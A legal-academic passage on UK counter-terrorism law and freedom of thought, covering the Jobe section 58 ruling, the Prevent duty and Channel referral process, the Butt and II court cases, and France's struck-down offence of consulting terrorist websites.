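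In June 2011 seven judges unanimously rejected the application as manifestly ill-founded, without a full examination of the merits. On Article 7, they said that new offences always involve some uncertainty until courts interpret them, and that the Lords had explained this one clearly. English juries already decided what was reasonable in many other cases, such as self-defence. The judges distinguished not knowing what can count as an excuse from not knowing whether a jury will accept a particular one. Jobe could not predict what a jury would decide, but that did not make the offence unforeseeable.

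The Court dealt with Article 10 in one paragraph. It did not decide whether Britain had interfered with Jobe's freedom of expression, but said that any interference had a basis in law and served national security and the prevention of crime. It also considered any interference necessary in a democratic society, especially as section 58 allowed for a reasonable excuse rather than banning possession outright. The Court called this "an entirely fair balance".

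The Court clearly rejected the argument that section 58 is too vague, and fairly clearly rejected the challenge under Article 10. It did not decide whether a conviction could breach the absolute right to hold a belief. Jobe might have argued that his did, because he had said in his defence statement for the criminal trial that all Muslims were obliged to take part in jihad. The Court would probably have replied, as it did to the Turkish military judge in *Kalaç*, that the state had acted on his conduct and not on his opinions.

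### Whether possession is close enough to thought

Jacqueline Hodgson and Victor Tadros criticised the Lords' decision in *How to Make a Terrorist Out of Nothing* (2009). They objected that the Lords' interpretation exposes people who are not terrorists to conviction for a terrorism offence. G, for example, would have had no defence even if everyone had believed that he only wanted to annoy his guards. Critics can fairly say that the state is then punishing him for what somebody else might do with the information.

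In *Beware terrorist lurking in your bookcase*, an openDemocracy writer describes searching her own computer and being surprised to find a US Army Ranger training handbook and a leaflet on preparing food in combat. She did not remember where they had come from. Under *G*, she would not have been guilty while she was unaware of the files, and the leaflet would hardly help a terrorist. The handbook might, however, and once she knew she had it, she would have to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse.

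The usual reply is that possession is conduct. A person must acquire the manual and keep it, knowing roughly what it is, so merely imagining a bomb is not enough. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2022), the lawyer who monitors these laws for the government, says the laws apply to what people do, whoever they are, and let the police act well before any violence. The Reviewer also accepts that precursor offences catch "some rather small fishes", including children and many people with autism or poor mental health.

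This reply is correct about the legal form of the offence, and it makes it difficult to bring a direct claim under the absolute right to freedom of thought. It does less to show that the punishment is fair. All four holders of the manual did the same thing, so the act cannot be the reason the plotter deserves prison and the researcher does not.

Defenders of section 58 say that prosecutors and juries prevent this problem. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to every prosecution, which the Lords took as a sign that Parliament did not want every breach prosecuted. Juries can acquit people whose excuses they find reasonable. These are real safeguards, but their record is mixed. Prosecutors chose to pursue G despite his illness, and they took Malik to trial partly over documents that they later conceded were outside the section.

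*A terrorist mindset*, an empirical study of British terrorism cases, found that prosecutors use "mindset material", meaning evidence of a suspect's outlook, to decide when to enforce broadly drafted offences. This is understandable, since a suspect's reading and writing may be the only evidence that separates a plotter from a student. But it means that a person's opinions can strongly affect whether he is prosecuted, even though they are not part of the offence. Kang won partly because South Korea had singled out prisoners for their political opinions, and a defendant in Britain could try a similar argument. Prosecutors would answer that they are using the defendant's opinions as evidence of danger, as courts do whenever they judge intention.

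A different defence might reduce the need for this kind of evidence. *(Un)reasonable excuses*, a note on later section 58 cases, recommends replacing the reasonable excuse defence with a broad defence of having a lawful object, which would depend on the type of activity, not on the defendant's version of it. If private study counted as a lawful object, the curious student could rely on it without asking a jury to approve of his friends or his way of life.

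## How Prevent became a legal duty and how a referral works, 2003 to 2015

Section 58 leaves people free to own extremist propaganda and to agree with it. Prevent reaches many people that offence does not cover, because it operates before anyone has committed a crime. It began in 2003 as one strand of a government strategy, and in 2015 Parliament made it a legal duty for schools, hospitals and other public bodies.

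### From violent extremism to extremism

Prevent has existed in some form since 2003, according to the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026). It belongs to CONTEST, the national counter-terrorism strategy, whose other strands aim to stop attacks, protect against them and limit the damage. After the London bombings of July 2005, ministers paid for local projects, mostly in Muslim communities, under the name "Preventing Violent Extremism". Channel began as a pilot in 2007.

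The coalition government that took office in 2010 thought this approach had failed. It complained that the programme had not confronted extremist ideology and that some of the money had reached extremist organisations. On 7 June 2011 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, announced a new strategy to the House of Commons and promised to work with universities, health care providers, faith groups, charities and prisons (Parallel Parliament, 2011).

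The new strategy defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values". It counted among these values individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law, and tolerance and respect towards people of other faiths and beliefs. The definition also covered calls for the death of British soldiers, but did not otherwise mention violence. Cruickshank (2020) describes this as a move from "violent extremism" to "extremism", which the state now defined by commitments it thought were in tension with British values.

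The definition went beyond violence because of a theory about how people become terrorists. Lord Carlile, who independently oversaw the review and supported its result, wrote in *Report to the Home Secretary of Independent Oversight of Prevent Review* (2011) that the strategy rested on "the basic assertion that extremism breeds terrorism". If the theory is right, officials who wait until someone endorses violence will act too late, because the ideas that make violence attractive have already taken hold. A definition limited to violence would also have let the government go on funding groups that condemned bombings but opposed democracy.

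However, the definition covers a great deal of peaceful politics. Someone who argues that religious rule should replace Parliament is vocally opposing democracy, even if he rejects violence. The words "vocal or active" do keep the definition within the forum externum, but they protect a person who despises democracy only as long as he keeps that view to himself. In 2024 the government adopted a different definition, based on the promotion of ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance.

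### The 2015 Act

Channel had spread across England and Wales by April 2012, but it had no statutory basis until the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015*. Section 26 of the Act created the Prevent duty, which applies to each "specified authority" listed in the Act when that authority exercises its functions. Coventry City Council's *Bodies within the scope of the Prevent Duty* names schools, councils, police forces, some NHS bodies, colleges, universities, prisons and probation providers, and gives 1 July 2015 as the date the duty became a legal requirement.

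The duty binds institutions, not individual staff. *Educators Resource*, a guide from Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, notes that people often mistake compulsory training for a personal legal obligation to refer pupils.

"Due regard" means that an institution must give proper weight to the risk of terrorism alongside its other responsibilities. It does not require a particular result, so a school that thinks carefully about a pupil and decides against a referral has not broken the law simply by making that decision.

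Ministers set out the details of the duty in statutory guidance issued under the Act. Authorities must have regard to this guidance, so they can depart from it for a good reason but cannot ignore it. The *Prevent Duty Guidance* (2025) uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for expectations and good practice. If an authority fails in its duty, the Home Secretary can give it directions, which a court can enforce. Universities must also have particular regard to freedom of speech, which later came up in litigation over Prevent.

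Section 26 refers only to terrorism, but the guidance also covers extremism. Under the current *Channel duty guidance*, updated in October 2025, practitioners should be alert to non-violent extremism, including "certain divisive or intolerant narratives" that they can reasonably link to terrorist ideologies.

Section 36 of the Act gives Channel its legal basis. Every local authority must have a panel, and under section 38 schools, health bodies and other partners must co-operate with the panel and the police. The Home Office's *Key principles of Prevent* (2026) states that, by law, a case can go to a panel only if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. This threshold does not apply to the teacher who makes the original referral. In 2015 only a chief officer of police could send a case to a panel, and Parliament gave local authorities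 the same power in 2019.

### From the classroom to the panel

Suppose a history teacher reads an essay in which a 15-year-old boy praises a far-right mass murderer, and then hears that he has been sending classmates the killer's videos. Under a procedure called "notice, check, share", she takes her concern to the staff member responsible for safeguarding, the protection of pupils from harm. If they decide to refer him, the school sends the police a national referral form describing their concerns, which do not have to identify an ideology. The Home Office says it would rather receive referrals that turn out to be groundless than miss someone who needs help, which gives a hesitant teacher a reason to refer.

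Neither the boy nor his parents need to consent to the referral, and they may not know about it.

Specialist police officers then make a "gateway assessment", checking intelligence records and police databases to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the boy is at risk of radicalisation. Suspicion is a lower standard than the belief that the Act requires before a case goes to a panel. If they find such grounds, a case officer asks the school, social services and health services what they know about him, and they should reply within five working days. The officer records the results in the Prevent Assessment Framework, a structured risk assessment introduced in September 2024.

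The boy's consent is not necessary at this stage either. Agencies can share information about him if data protection law gives them another basis, such as a statutory function. The guidance treats consent to share information separately from consent to receive support.

The guidance's examples of people who might meet the threshold include those "accessing extremist materials" and those who show signs of intolerance towards other ethnic groups. A panel should not adopt a case without a terrorism concern, but an officer could cite these examples to justify sending it a pupil who has only read and talked.

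Most school referrals do not get that far. The Children's Commissioner's *Children referred to the Prevent programme* (2026) found that 79% of referrals of children in the year to March 2025 closed without progressing. At least 65% of referrals from education went back to education, so the teacher may see the case return to her school with little added.

The boy might never learn that any of this had happened. According to the guidance, officials may not need to contact a person whose case the panel does not adopt, because a privacy notice on the Home Office website may be enough notice. The police still keep a record of the referral. If someone refers him again, a senior officer must now approve any decision to close the case, according to the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' report* (2026).

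If the police send his case forward, it goes to a panel chaired by a senior council officer. A police officer attends, along with people from services such as education, health and social care, but the boy and his parents may not attend. The members must decide at their first meeting whether to adopt the case, by a majority if they cannot agree. They may not "monitor" him without adopting it. The minutes record their decision and reasons. There are 159 panels, and the National Audit Office warned that a growing number of borderline cases made inconsistent decisions more likely. The same essay could therefore lead to an offer of support in one town but not in another.

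### The offer of support

The panel seeks consent only after it adopts the case. It chooses a suitable professional to approach the family, who may not have heard of the referral until then. Because the boy is under 18, a parent or guardian must agree, normally by signing a form. The professional must explain why the panel is offering support, the programme's aims and how officials will use the boy's personal data. The guidance requires consent to be informed, explicit and free from coercion or duress.

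Much of the support is ordinary, such as careers advice, anger management, mental health treatment or help with housing. But in every case the panel must consider using an "intervention provider", a mentor approved by the Home Office who assesses and may challenge the person's "ideological, theological or fixated thinking".

Channel comes closest to the forum internum in these sessions. The mentor sends the case officer a written report within five working days of each one. In a case study in the guidance, a panel restarted a 15-year-old's sessions partly to look for "disguised compliance", that is, to find out whether the pupil's beliefs had really changed or the pupil was only pretending. Under the Human Rights Committee's general comment, nobody may compel a person to reveal their thoughts, so the lawfulness of such a session depends heavily on whether the consent was real.

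The panel normally reviews the case every month and closes it once the risk has fallen far enough. It tells the boy that the case is closed and, if his family has been a good influence, writes to his parents. It must review the case at least twice more, 6 and 12 months after closure, using police checks and new information from other services. If the police decide at any point that he has become too dangerous for Channel, they can take over the case or begin a criminal investigation.

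### What has changed since 2015

The main steps of this pathway were in place by 2015, but officials now describe and record them differently. The guidance used to refer to protecting "vulnerable people" and now refers to people "susceptible to radicalisation", although the Act still uses "vulnerable". The change matters because a person can be susceptible without needing care or protection. The *Key principles* also made explicit that the police and panels can take on the case of someone who has no clear ideology.

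Until May 2024, officials kept referrals and Channel cases in separate databases and counted a case as adopted only once the person had consented. They now use a single system and count a case as adopted when the panel decides to adopt it, so the statistics can show how many people decline support. Since January 2025, some people under investigation for terrorism offences have been able to receive Channel support.

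### Safeguarding or counter-terrorism

Ministers compare Prevent to child protection. A teacher who suspects a pupil is involved with a gang reports it without waiting for proof or the family's permission. The *Prevent duty guidance* places the duty alongside long-established duties to protect people from drug abuse, gangs and sexual exploitation. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the programme works in the "non-criminal space", a referral does not lead to a criminal record, and Channel support is voluntary. Under the Channel guidance, taking part should have no negative consequences unless evidence of a crime emerges.

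This argument is a serious one for the boy in the example. If he is lonely and a stranger online is sending him propaganda, a good mentor may keep him from downloading a bomb-making manual and facing a charge under section 58. The National Audit Office found evidence that Channel helps the people who receive support, but also said that proving Prevent reduces terrorism is inherently difficult.

Critics reply that child protection exists to protect the child, whereas Prevent also treats the child as a possible danger. The Home Office accepts that it considers harm from a person as well as harm to them. A school can refer a pupil who does not meet the usual safeguarding thresholds, and the form goes to the police. The first statutory *Channel Duty Guidance* (2015) classed the Channel provisions as counter-terrorism measures because their ultimate objective is to prevent terrorism, and the current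 edition keeps that description. The government's comparison with child protection therefore fairly describes how many of the people running Prevent work, but does not fully describe the programme's purpose.

The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eroding Trust* (2016) listed the use of "pre-criminality", non-violent extremism and British values among Prevent's structural flaws. Prevent Watch (2025) argued that Prevent leads to surveillance of lawful expression and referrals of children who pose no security risk. Critics also object to calling the process consensual. Before anyone asks the boy's parents to agree, the police have searched their databases for him, several agencies have shared information about him and a panel has discussed him in his absence.

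That describes the pathway accurately, but it is mainly a complaint about privacy, which is a qualified right. Child protection also involves inquiries that families have not agreed to. An argument based on freedom of thought has to focus on the later stage, when an official offers to discuss the boy's beliefs with him and he or his parents can refuse.

### What follows a refusal

If nobody secures consent within three months, the panel must close the case. The police then consider whether there is enough concern to move it to a "police-led partnership", in which they and other agencies manage the person using many of the same methods as Channel. The reviews at 6 and 12 months still take place, because the panel adopted the case before it asked for consent. The Act also lets the panel make further assessments of someone who has refused.

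Although support is described as voluntary, a parent's refusal does not always end the process. If parents refuse and the child seems to be at risk of significant harm, the panel must involve social services. If the risk is below the threshold for social care but the child is receptive, the police can consider offering support through a police-led partnership without the parents' consent.

The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) contains the first official figures on consent. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted 1,472 cases. Among the 1,383 with a recorded outcome, 767 people (55%) consented and 616 (45%) did not. Some of the 616 may never have answered, but a figure this high makes it unlikely that people are generally too afraid to refuse. The consent rate was 71% for those aged 11 to 15 and 23% for those aged 41 to 50. Parents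 may welcome help with a troubled child, or they may find it harder to say no when a school is involved, but the figures do not show which.

The Home Office did not publish how many refusers the police went on to manage, but its other figures allow a rough inference. By late September 2025, 1,123 of the adopted cases had closed. Officials recorded no further radicalisation concerns in 949 of these, and in the other 174 the person withdrew or the panel withdrew them. If panels closed the case of everyone who did not consent, as the guidance requires, at least 442 of the 616 people who refused must be among the 949. Most refusers would then have left Channel with no further radicalisation concerns recorded. This inference depends on the accuracy of records from a new system that the Home Office is still improving.

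These figures help the government's case, but they do not show what happened to the remaining refusers or whether anyone lost a job or a school place. Under Kang's case, the reason for any such consequence matters. If the police step in because a person turned down a mentor, he has a stronger argument that the state is penalising him for keeping his beliefs to himself than if they would have managed him anyway because of evidence that he was dangerous. In the latter situation, his refusal made no difference. The guidance allows either, since the police have to decide whether "sufficient concerns remain", and an officer may well regard the refusal itself as a concern. Parents who know this have a reason to sign the form even if they do not want the mentor.

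## Challenges to Prevent in the English courts, from 2015

The first legal challenge to the new Prevent guidance, as Stanford noted in *Case comment* (2019), came from Salman Butt, a writer and speaker who had not been referred to Channel. The government had named him in a press release. He complained that the guidance stopped him from speaking to students and that officials were keeping material about him. He lost in the High Court in 2017 and won a small part of his appeal in 2019.

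### The press release

On 17 September 2015 the Prime Minister's Office and the Home Office announced that revised Prevent guidance would take effect the next day, with a separate document for universities. They referred to 70 campus events featuring "hate speakers" and named six people, including Butt, as having expressed views contrary to British values.

The naming was an oversight, according to the High Court's judgment in *Butt v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2017). The information came from the Extremism Analysis Unit, a Home Office research team that ministers had set up in December 2014. The unit had told colleagues they could publish the number of events but nothing more specific, and the press offices missed the instruction.

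Butt has a doctorate in biochemistry and edits Islam21C, a website about Islam and current affairs. His barrister said that Butt's religious views might be called orthodox and conservative. Butt denied that he was an extremist or opposed democracy, and pointed out that his website had condemned ISIS. After the press release, universities stopped inviting him. He turned down some other invitations to spare his hosts embarrassment.

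The unit researched Butt individually only after the government had named him, because his MP had asked for the evidence. Officials searched Google, Facebook, Twitter and his website for about a fortnight. They concluded that he did not "routinely expound views in public" contrary to British values, but had still actively opposed those values. They cited his remarks on homosexuality and female genital mutilation, and his support for what the campaign group CAGE had said about the ISIS killer known as Jihadi John. The judge, Mr Justice Ouseley, made no finding about Butt's views. The High Court dismissed Butt's separate libel claim over the press release, and that decision was under appeal in March 2019, according to Brick Court Chambers.

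### The disputed paragraph

Butt's main target was paragraph 11 of the guidance for universities. It advised a university to consider whether a speaker was likely to express extremist views that risked drawing people into terrorism or were shared by terrorist groups. If so, the university should cancel the event unless it was "entirely convinced" that it could fully mitigate the risk, for example by putting an opponent on the same platform.

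Under the Education (No. 2) Act 1986, universities also have a duty to take reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful free speech for staff, students and visiting speakers. The 2015 Act requires universities to have "particular regard" to this duty, and requires the same of the Home Secretary when issuing guidance to them.

### Why the High Court dismissed the claim

Butt argued first that the Home Office's guidance went beyond the 2015 Act, because the Act dealt with terrorism and the guidance dealt with non-violent extremism. Ouseley disagreed, reading the guidance as covering non-violent extremism only where it risked drawing people into terrorism. In his example, someone who calls adultery a sin is not an extremist for that reason, while someone who argues for stoning adulterers to death is a violent extremist. The difficult case is a speaker who wants Parliament to legalise the stoning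 by democratic means. Ouseley thought this could be non-violent extremism that risks drawing people into terrorism, because a listener who accepted the aim might come to see the democratic process as an impious obstacle.

The Home Secretary offered no case studies or statistics to show that non-violent extremism leads people to terrorism. Ouseley acknowledged this, but thought it reasonable to suppose that at least some people move from one to the other. He accepted the theory, which Lord Carlile had called a "basic assertion" in 2011, largely because he gave considerable weight to the judgement of Parliament and ministers, who had adopted it.

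Ouseley agreed with Butt about what paragraph 11 meant. He thought full mitigation would be "nigh-on impossible" with some speakers. But the paragraph was only guidance, so a university could consider it, decide that its free-speech duty mattered more, and lawfully hold the event. Ouseley read the speaker policies of five universities and found them careful. At Cambridge, for example, only a special referral group could refuse an event because of the Prevent duty, and only in exceptional circumstances. He said that if a university got the balance wrong, the remedy was to challenge that university.

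Ouseley also rejected Butt's claims under Article 10 (expression) and Article 8 (privacy) of the European Convention. He found that Butt had not shown that the guidance had affected him, and that any interference would be justified because a speaker has no right to an invitation, can reach students by other means and faces no penalty for what he says. On privacy, he noted that Butt had published his views to persuade people.

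### What changed on appeal

Three judges heard the appeal in *R (Butt) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* in December 2018 and gave judgment in March 2019. They agreed with Ouseley that the guidance as a whole was within the Home Secretary's powers, provided that "extremism" meant extremism that risked drawing people into terrorism. The guidance therefore gives a university no reason to turn away a speaker whose opposition to democracy carries no such risk. Butt's lawyers objected that nobody could apply this distinction in practice, and the judges did not explain how a university administrator could.

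The Court of Appeal disagreed with Ouseley about paragraph 11, mainly because it had a different reader in mind. Ouseley had imagined a university official who weighed the paragraph against the institution's other duties. The court thought that even a well-educated official would probably assume the Home Office had already done the weighing, because this was the most specific guidance available and was written in "trenchant terms". The Home Secretary had to give universities a "sufficiently balanced and accurate" account of their competing duties, and had not done so. According to the court's press summary, *Butt (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2019), the judges declared the guidance unlawful to that extent and quashed it.

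This was a narrow defeat for the government. The judges thought that a balanced version of the paragraph would be "very easily achievable". The Home Office, in its *Statement in response to Prevent Duty Guidance judgment* (2019), pointed out that it had won on four of the five grounds and that the Prevent duty itself was unaffected. According to Stanford, the same paragraph, or one very like it, also appeared in the guidance for further education colleges in England and Wales and in both sets of Scottish guidance.

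Butt's successful ground was also statutory. The Home Secretary had neglected a duty under the 2015 Act, and without that duty this argument would have failed. The judges did not find that the paragraph violated anyone's right to free expression.

### The privacy claim

Butt's privacy claim took up most of the appeal judgment. He relied on the case of Catt, a peaceful protester whose attendance at demonstrations the police had recorded in a domestic extremism database. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the state interferes with private life when it systematically collects and stores even public information about a person, but it found the interference justified in Catt's case. In January 2019, while the judges were still considering Butt's appeal, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Catt's favour. It held that the police had no pressing need to keep the material, some of it more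 than six years old, on a man they did not consider dangerous. It also gave weight to the fact that the records revealed his political opinions, which deserve a higher level of protection.

The Court of Appeal distinguished Catt's case. It held that Article 8 applies only if a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that Butt had none in opinions he published to win people over. The judges found it notable that he claimed both a right to spread his views and a right to stop officials from recording them.

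The judges also found nothing systematic about the unit's work. It had handled information about Butt on three occasions. On the first two, his name appeared in digests of campus events from Student Rights, a project of the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank. The third was the search that followed his MP's question. The judges called the results "scant". They added that any interference would have been justified, partly because Butt could ask to see his data at any time. They also rejected his argument that the unit had put him under covert surveillance, saying it would be "absurd" to treat every internet search as covert because its subject does not know about it.

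Butt's argument was stronger than the judgment suggests. He had published his opinions but not the government's conclusion that he was an extremist, and his barrister argued that this label carried its own stigma. The judges replied that a person may lose some privacy by courting publicity, which is a good answer about his opinions but less convincing about the label. Butt later sought permission to take this part of the case to the Supreme Court.

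### The question nobody argued

Neither court decided whether Prevent interferes with the forum internum. Butt's lawyers cited Article 9, but as the right to manifest religion, and they accepted that it added nothing to their argument about expression, so the judges had no reason to consider the absolute right to hold a belief.

The facts would not have helped them much, because nobody had questioned Butt about his faith, sent him a mentor or offered him anything to change his mind. He wanted to speak in public, which belongs to the forum externum. A better claimant would be someone inside Channel, such as a pupil whose college told him to discuss his beliefs with a mentor or leave. Such claimants are probably rare, because people who dislike the offer can usually refuse it, and those who accept have signed a consent form.

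### Proving a chilling effect

Critics of Prevent often say it has a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid lawful speech, reading or inquiry for fear of official consequences. Butt tried to prove this and failed. Under section 7 of the Human Rights Act, only a "victim" of an unlawful act can rely on Convention rights against a public body, so he had to show that the guidance had directly affected him or was likely to.

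Butt had no evidence that any university had withdrawn an invitation because of the guidance. In his first witness statement he mostly blamed the lost invitations on the press release, which was separate from the guidance. Mr Justice Ouseley treated Butt's decision to decline other invitations as his own choice. Butt called this self-censorship, but he faced no threat to his livelihood, family or safety if he spoke.

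Ouseley also found the claimant's supporting evidence unpersuasive, and called the evidence as a whole "clamorous". A professor at SOAS, a London university, testified that her research showed Muslims becoming fearful and censoring themselves, and that the approval process for speakers discouraged student groups from inviting anyone. Another academic described a conference on racism and Islamophobia at Huddersfield University, which the organisers cancelled in July 2016 after speakers refused to sign up to the university's policy on external speakers. Ouseley thought this showed only that some speakers disliked the policy.

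The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lets people challenge a law that nobody has yet used against them. In *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), it ruled for a historian who had written about the fate of the Armenians in 1915. Prosecutors had declined to charge him with "denigrating Turkishness", but he could still be prosecuted later, and he had toned down his academic work because of that risk. The Court has also let people challenge secret surveillance without proving that they were under it. Ouseley distinguished these cases because Butt risked no prosecution and could find out by asking what the Home Office held on him.

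This makes a chilling effect very hard to challenge in court when officials act through institutions and punish nobody. Suppose a student thinks of inviting Butt, looks at the university's form for controversial speakers and invites somebody else. The university has refused nothing, the student has made a free choice and Butt never hears about it. Ouseley thought that people who had wanted to invite Butt would probably tell him if the plan was dropped. That may be true when a committee votes against him, but not when the student never suggests his name.

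He also relied on the fact that no university had complained about the guidance. This carries some weight, since universities have lawyers and readily defend academic freedom. But the funding council that monitored their compliance with the Prevent duty expected them to justify any view that part of the guidance did not apply, so they had a reason not to complain.

There is still a good case for the victim rule. A court cannot judge whether a restriction is proportionate without knowing who wanted to speak, what he meant to say and why the university refused. Without the rule, anyone who disliked a policy could ask a judge to rule on it in the abstract. Ouseley did not rule out a claim by a speaker whose event was cancelled, or by his host.

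The Court of Appeal agreed that Butt had shown no "concrete impact" and so could not claim under Article 10. The same judges had ruled against paragraph 11 because of its likely effect on a typical reader, without proof that it had misled anyone. These conclusions are legally consistent because the paragraph 11 challenge concerned whether the Home Secretary had drafted the guidance properly. The judges held that Butt had enough of an interest to bring that challenge at common law because the government had publicly singled him out. A claimant who suspects a chilling effect but cannot prove it therefore has a more promising argument in breach of statutory duty, although winning may lead only to a redraft.

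The Home Office said after the appeal that the court had agreed that the guidance "did not breach Dr Butt's freedom of speech rights". That is a fair report of the result, but the appeal judges did not endorse Ouseley's view that any interference would be proportionate. They said such matters "fall away", and Ouseley had accepted that a different claimant might raise the issue again.

### An 11-year-old's police record

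In December 2015 an online tutor told the Department for Education that she was worried about an 11-year-old boy, whom the courts call II. He was later the claimant in *R (II) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2020). According to the High Court, the tutor said that he talked about America being evil, was obsessed with killing the Prime Minister, liked *Game of Thrones* for the beheadings and had changed his email address to "@ISbeards". The department passed her concerns to the Metropolitan Police in February 2016.

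The police rated the risk as low from the start, and neither his old school nor his new one had any concerns about extremism. In March two officers visited his mother, who was shocked. She said she did not let him watch *Game of Thrones*, could see his online accounts, and knew he had written a letter to David Cameron about peace and unity. The officers asked which mosque he attended. She said he did not go to one, because she would be separated from him there and anybody could talk to him. In the file about the boy's remarks to his tutor, an officer noted that she seemed to have "a liberal view of her religion".

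Another officer then arranged to see the boy, but his mother cancelled the meeting and asked in writing whether this was happening under Prevent and, if so, why nobody had told her. The police closed the case on 20 June 2016 but kept the data. Police Oracle, in *Retention of data after Prevent referral breached right to privacy*, reported that his details were on ten databases. In April 2019 the police refused his mother's requests to delete the data.

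Mrs Justice Steyn gave judgment in September 2020, when II was 16. She held that the police had violated Article 8 and sections 35 and 39 of the Data Protection Act 2018 by continuing to keep the data, but had not breached the public sector equality duty, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Court finds retention of data obtained under Prevent Strategy*. The original decision to keep a record after closing the case was lawful, according to *Bobby Talalay represents the MPS in a data retention judicial review* (2020), by 5 Essex, the chambers of the barrister who represented the police. The police broke the law by still holding the data almost five years after the referral. The UK Police Law Blog concluded from the case that the police should delete personal data once they can no longer identify a policing purpose for it.

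The judge found that the police had underestimated the significance of keeping a record of views that II had allegedly expressed at 11. *Court finds data retention by the Metropolitan Police Service*, by his solicitors, Deighton Pierce Glynn, reports that she accepted he would continue to fear disclosure, particularly to universities, for as long as the police kept the record. This fear helped II's case because storing the record already interfered with his privacy, and the fear showed how serious the interference was. Fear had not helped Butt, who had to rely on other people's fear to prove that there was any interference with his speech at all.

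The ruling concerns how long the police may keep such a record. II had also challenged the general policy on keeping children's Prevent data, but withdrew that part of the claim in June 2020. He did not ask the judge to decide whether the tutor should have reported his remarks or whether the police should have asked his mother about mosques.

### Watching the critics

In September 2026 the charity Rights & Security International published documents about another set of records. Smith (2026), in *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent*, reported that the Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, a Home Office-linked body that handles complaints about Prevent, logged 77 "observations" about critics of the programme between March 2024 and February 2025. Most came from the social media site X. Many were posts by individuals, but the unit also collected newspaper articles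 and material from or about organisations such as Hope Not Hate and the Open Rights Group. The Home Office initially refused to release the information, and released it only after the charity won an appeal to the Information Commissioner.

According to the official explanation, the unit treats the material as "open-source complaints", stores it internally and tries to verify the claims. This could be innocent, since a complaints body that notices a parent's angry post about a referral might reasonably look into it. It is harder to see why the unit would need to keep the post afterwards. Smith said it was unclear what else the unit did with the information or whether it had used automated tools to find it.

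Anyone on the list who wanted to sue would have to overcome the precedent set by Butt's case. The posts were public and presumably meant to be read, and 77 entries spread over many people and organisations do not look like a systematic record of any one of them. A critic whose posts the unit had collected repeatedly and kept for years would have a better claim, because he could rely on the European Court's ruling for Catt. A claim under Article 10 would be harder still. Critics who did not know about the log before September 2026 could not have held back from posting because of it, so they would have to show that they had stopped posting since then.

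## From possessing to viewing, 2017 to 2021

Jobe's application to Strasbourg concerned files he possessed. Someone who reads the same manual in a web browser without saving it has done even less, and a law against that comes very close to punishing reading. France and Britain passed such laws within three years of each other. The Constitutional Council struck down the French offence twice in 2017, and the British one has been in force since April 2019.

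### What the French offence covered

A French law of 3 June 2016 made "habitual consultation" of terrorist websites an offence. It applied to anyone who habitually visited a site that showed killings to directly incite or glorify terrorism. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a fine of €30,000. The law exempted people who visited in good faith, in the normal course of a profession that informs the public, for scientific research or to obtain evidence for a court.

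Unlike section 58, the French offence concerned propaganda, so a visitor could commit it without learning anything useful to an attacker. According to the Council, its purpose was to prevent the indoctrination of people who might later commit terrorist acts. The law therefore targeted the ideas people took in much more directly than section 58 did.

The challenge came from a man the published decisions call David P. According to The Independent, a court in Angers had sentenced him to two years for the offence, and he had also received sentences for other crimes. In France, a party to a case can ask whether a statute respects constitutional rights. The Cour de cassation, the country's highest criminal court, referred David P.'s question to the Council. If the Council finds a provision unconstitutional, its decision repeals it for everyone.

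### The first decision

In *M. David P* (10 February 2017), the Conseil constitutionnel relied on Article 11 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which protects the free communication of thoughts and opinions. It held that this freedom now includes access to websites, because of their importance to democratic life and the expression of ideas. Legislators may limit this freedom to protect public order and prevent crime, but any limit must be necessary, suited to its purpose and proportionate.

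To assess necessity, the Council reviewed the offences and powers that already existed. French law punished people for joining a group that was preparing an attack, for recruiting others, and for inciting or publicly glorifying terrorism. It also punished anyone who prepared an attack alone, if they had obtained or looked for dangerous objects and had done something else as well, such as habitually visiting terrorist websites. Investigators could intercept messages, bug premises and capture computer data, and the intelligence services had similar powers. Officials could ask publishers and hosts to remove material, and a judge could shut down a site.

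The authorities could therefore already monitor people who read these sites. They could also arrest and punish a reader whose behaviour also revealed a terrorist intention, even before he began to carry out a plan. The new offence extended punishment only to readers who had shown no such intention.

The Council then considered proportionality. A visitor could be convicted without wanting to commit terrorist acts, and even without proof that he had shown support for the site's ideology. Anyone without a recognised professional or scholarly reason faced two years in prison for visiting a site several times. The exemption for good faith did not solve the problem, because legislators had not made clear in the parliamentary debates what they meant by it. People could not tell which sites they could lawfully visit, and the Council thought this created uncertainty about using the internet to look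 for information at all.

### Why adherence did not save the second version

Legislators brought the offence back 18 days later, in a law of 28 February 2017. They replaced the good faith exemption with a requirement that the visitor have no "legitimate reason", and added reporting a site to the authorities to the examples of such a reason. For a conviction, the visits also had to be accompanied by a manifestation of adherence to the ideology expressed on the site.

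This looks like a response to the first decision, which had mentioned that the law required neither a terrorist intention nor any sign of adherence. Legislators added a requirement for a sign of adherence, but not for a terrorist intention. David P. challenged the new version too, arguing among other things that it presumed guilt, because nobody in his position could show that he had visited a site without meaning to become radicalised.

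The Conseil constitutionnel struck down the new version in *Decision no. 2017-682 QPC of 15 December 2017*, mainly because reading a site and showing agreement with it do not, by themselves, establish an intention to commit terrorist acts. Under the offence, a man who believed that a caliphate should rule France, said so and watched its videos online every night could be punished for his repeated visits to the website, even if he never planned to hurt anyone.

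The new requirement also made the exemption harder to understand. The examples of a legitimate reason were journalism, research, evidence and reporting, and the Council thought it unlikely that someone who supported the ideology would fit any of them. If the offence applied only to supporters, it was unclear whom the exemption could help. The argument that the offence was necessary had also weakened, because a law of October 2017 had given officials further powers to supervise and monitor individuals.

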